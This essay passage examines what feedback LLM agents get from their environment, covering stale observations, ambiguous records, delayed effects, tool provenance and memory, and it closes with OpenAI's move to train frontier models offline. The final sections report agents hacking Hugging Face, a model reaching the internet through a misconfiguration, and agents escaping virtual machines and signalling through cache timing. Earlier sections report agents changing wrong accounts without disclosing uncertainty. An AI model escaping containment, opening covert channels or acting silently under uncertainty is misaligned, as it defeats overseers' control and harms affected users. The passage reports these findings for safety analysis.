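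An agent is sometimes right not to make another observation. Kausik and colleagues penalize every action, so the best policy stops when another observation would be worth less than its penalty. Suppose a restore test costs $20, the backups have a 5% chance of being broken, and finding out now would save $10,000 if they are. The expected saving is $500, so the test is well worth running. Kausik and colleagues suspect that language models stop too early because their training rewards giving a plausible answer immediately.

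One gate ends a search when the agent keeps making similar queries and getting back text it has already seen. It cut token use by up to 39% without lowering accuracy. But repetitive results show only that similar queries have stopped returning new text. If the gate stops an agent that has read only the manual, the agent should report that it has not tested restoring from a backup.

### Facts nobody wrote down

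Many facts exist only in people's heads. Someone may have changed a key without telling anyone, and if several people are named Sophia Silva, no database records which one a user means. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look up a fact if a read-only action can settle it, and otherwise ask the user.

One test on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Another version of the search also required the customer's street, so the agent had to ask the user for it, and returned an account only if the street matched. Task completion then stayed close to its level with one customer, provided that the user knew the street and answered truthfully.

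Users can also be wrong. In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or deactivate a record, and the tool reported that something still belonged to that record, such as a file in a folder. When the user made no comment, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs on average. When the user falsely claimed that the record was empty, they went ahead in only 28% and opened the contents about three times as often. They seem to have treated the claim as something to check. But when the user falsely said that only one reservation matched, 18 agents acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%, and opened the second record no more often.

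Deployed agents lack these facts mostly because answering questions takes up users' time and keeping records takes up staff time. If nobody remembers a fact, the agent can learn it only from a test or a measuring instrument.

### Changes since the last look

An observation can go out of date while the agent is still working. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes a clinic-booking task in which the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. The page with the current location remained available. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in two when it included a reminder to check and a link, and in 15 when it displayed the new location.

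In another task, the agent had to approve an insurance payment of

min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit),

and the limit changed before it did the calculation. For a claim of $900 with a deductible of $100, a cut in the limit from $1,000 to $600 reduces the correct payment from $800 to $600. Here Opus 5 checked again without a reminder and got all ten cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, or nine when the approval page showed the current policy, though this gain was not significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. These are small experiments in an artificial workplace, but they show that an agent that rechecks in one application may not do so in another.

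The agent could have checked the current value by loading one page. The application's designers can make this check unnecessary by showing the value when the agent decides what to do. They can also give each record a version number and reject any change based on an old version, as many databases do.

*ACCORD* (2026) puts the check in the agent's own software, where a second agent intercepts each proposed change and gathers the evidence that change requires. neosimbionte, in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, reports that the full system raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate on the AppWorld benchmark from 63.7% to 78.0%, and from 42.0% to 62.6% on harder tasks. Interception accounted for only 6.0 points of the first gain and 2.2 points of the second, and prompting and earlier exploration accounted for the rest. The second agent may reuse evidence from earlier in the session, which would not show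 whether anything had changed since it was gathered.

### Effects after the session ends

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a customer record or a configuration file. The agent then sees the updated record, a success message or an error. A success message means the system accepted the edit, but the edit's consequences may not appear until the next invoice or restart. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, the customer whose account an agent wrongly changed was not part of the conversation and so could not object.

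Being able to undo an action helps only if someone knows it may need undoing. When Zhao and colleagues made actions reversible for 13 earlier agents, 12 of them acted even though the search had counted two matching records. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Part of this gap is technical, because nobody can observe next month's effects today. The rest comes from a choice about when the agent's work ends. A scheduled program could restore a sample file every month and, if the restore failed, start a new session with the error message, which would give the agent evidence of the delayed outcome.

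### What another action would have done

An agent that always restores files from the weekly copies may learn nothing about the nightly ones, even after a thousand successes.

Zhao and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem. When the search showed one record but counted two, agents rarely acted in runs where they had opened the second record, but they acted in about three-quarters of the others. Agents that choose to look may be more cautious anyway, so this difference doesn't show that opening the record would have stopped them in the other runs. The researchers could, however, measure the effect of listing both records, because they assigned the search used in each run. Among 18 agents that acted reliably on a single record, replacing the count with a full list lowered the rate of acting on two records from 65% to 24%.

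Deployed agents usually do not observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. The reason is partly technical, since nobody can try two actions from the same starting point outside a simulator. A live agent can try the alternatives on randomly chosen cases, but some of those cases will get the worse option.

### Where a piece of input came from

Even when a model has not invented a tool's result, the returned text may be old, or its author may have no authority over the question.

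neosimbionte describes EnvTrustBench, a set of 55 cases in which agents encounter such evidence. The agents followed it in 83.3% of runs, although they had a way to check it. That isn't an everyday error rate, because the benchmark's designers had filled it with misleading information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents whose tools return accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none, and finds that misleading tools can be worse than no evidence. It locates the main danger in feedback that keeps misdirecting the agent, as opposed to one bad result followed by good ones.

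Much of this gap comes from how harnesses are designed. The harness usually has a record of which tool produced a text and when, but many harnesses put everything into one stream and leave the model to sort it out. neosimbionte proposes keeping a separate, smaller set of claims that may justify an action, and adding a claim only after software has checked its source, date and authority. This check might block a lot of legitimate work, and nobody has tested the full proposal. A digital signature can prove which server sent a message, but not that the server's information is correct.

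### Learning that lasts

Most deployed agents have fixed weights, so an agent that discovers on Monday that the nightly backups are unreadable will not know this in Tuesday's session unless the harness saved it. Saving it may not be enough, because Kausik and colleagues classify an agent's past conversations as a hidden state, which the agent can learn from only by searching for the right entry.

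Wang and colleagues note that an agent can repeat a misjudgment even within one task, because new information can obscure the signs of the earlier one. Their system records where the planner's choice differs from the more stable plan and uses these differences to constrain later plans.

Developers could instead update the weights after every session. That would be expensive, and a model that changed every day would need daily testing. One user's mistaken correction could also affect every other user. Saved notes are easier to inspect and delete than weight changes, but a person or program has to decide which notes to keep, and neither can do so reliably from text alone when a note's truth depends on the outside world.

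### Does an agent need to see its own effects?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a system without this kind of feedback is not really an agent. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. A person who expects to be warm and feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. The coat works as a response because its effect reaches the senses. On this view, agency needs a closed loop in which a system acts and then senses what its action did, and a model that only continues a text never finds out what its words have done. ("Closed" here means that the effects return to the system, so it is almost the opposite of a closed loop of agents that receive nothing from outside.)

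The reply is that a chat or tool session already forms a feedback loop between a model and its environment. The model observes its environment through the context window, and the environment is whatever else adds text there, such as a user or a program. A model that runs a command and reads the error has observed an effect of its own action. The loop requires that the model's actions influence what it receives, so a model that receives the same ten documents whatever it writes is not in a loop with the people who wrote them.

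Some loops are also slow. A model's text may reach the web and later enter its successors' training data, and people disagree about whether a loop that takes months to close should count as feedback.

Agents with tools can observe some effects of their actions, but those observations only provide evidence about things that affect the result. For example, an agent that saves a report and then finds it in the directory listing has observed an effect of its action. That observation gives it no information about the encryption key, because saving a report doesn't depend on the key.

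### Channels closed on purpose

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

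Instead of the web, the models have what Engadget calls an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages, plus browsers and code tools in a closed environment. They can still learn by running programs and practise finding and reading pages. But a cached page doesn't show what has changed since it was saved, or how the live site would respond to an action. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch, reports that it is unknown how well this will work compared with the open internet. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers to track models' growing suspicion that they are being tested. An agent with this suspicion may doubt whether its surroundings are real.

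IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports OpenAI's view that internet access is useful for teaching web skills but lets a capable, misaligned agent affect systems outside the company's control. Even a request to read a page sends text to someone else's computer. Experiments require more than reading, because an agent has to be able to change a setting to find out what the change does.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought great cost and delays. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by UNN, said that cutting data centres off from the internet involved huge overhead and that it was unclear whether the security benefits would justify it for one company acting alone. Isolation is also incomplete. When OpenAI had agents attack its containment, they found ways to escape from virtual machines and to communicate by timing a processor's cache. OpenAI says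 it has disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several of these machines.

OpenAI restricts what a model can access during training and most evaluation. Once employees use the model for practical work, it can reach more of the internet, internal messages and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

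The company with the backups faces a smaller version of the same trade-off. An agent that holds the encryption key and can run any restore could find out whether the backups work, but it could also read everybody's files or overwrite the current ones. A separate program could instead restore a sample into an empty folder, compare it with the originals and report to the agent only whether they match. The agent would then need neither the key nor permission to change the files.
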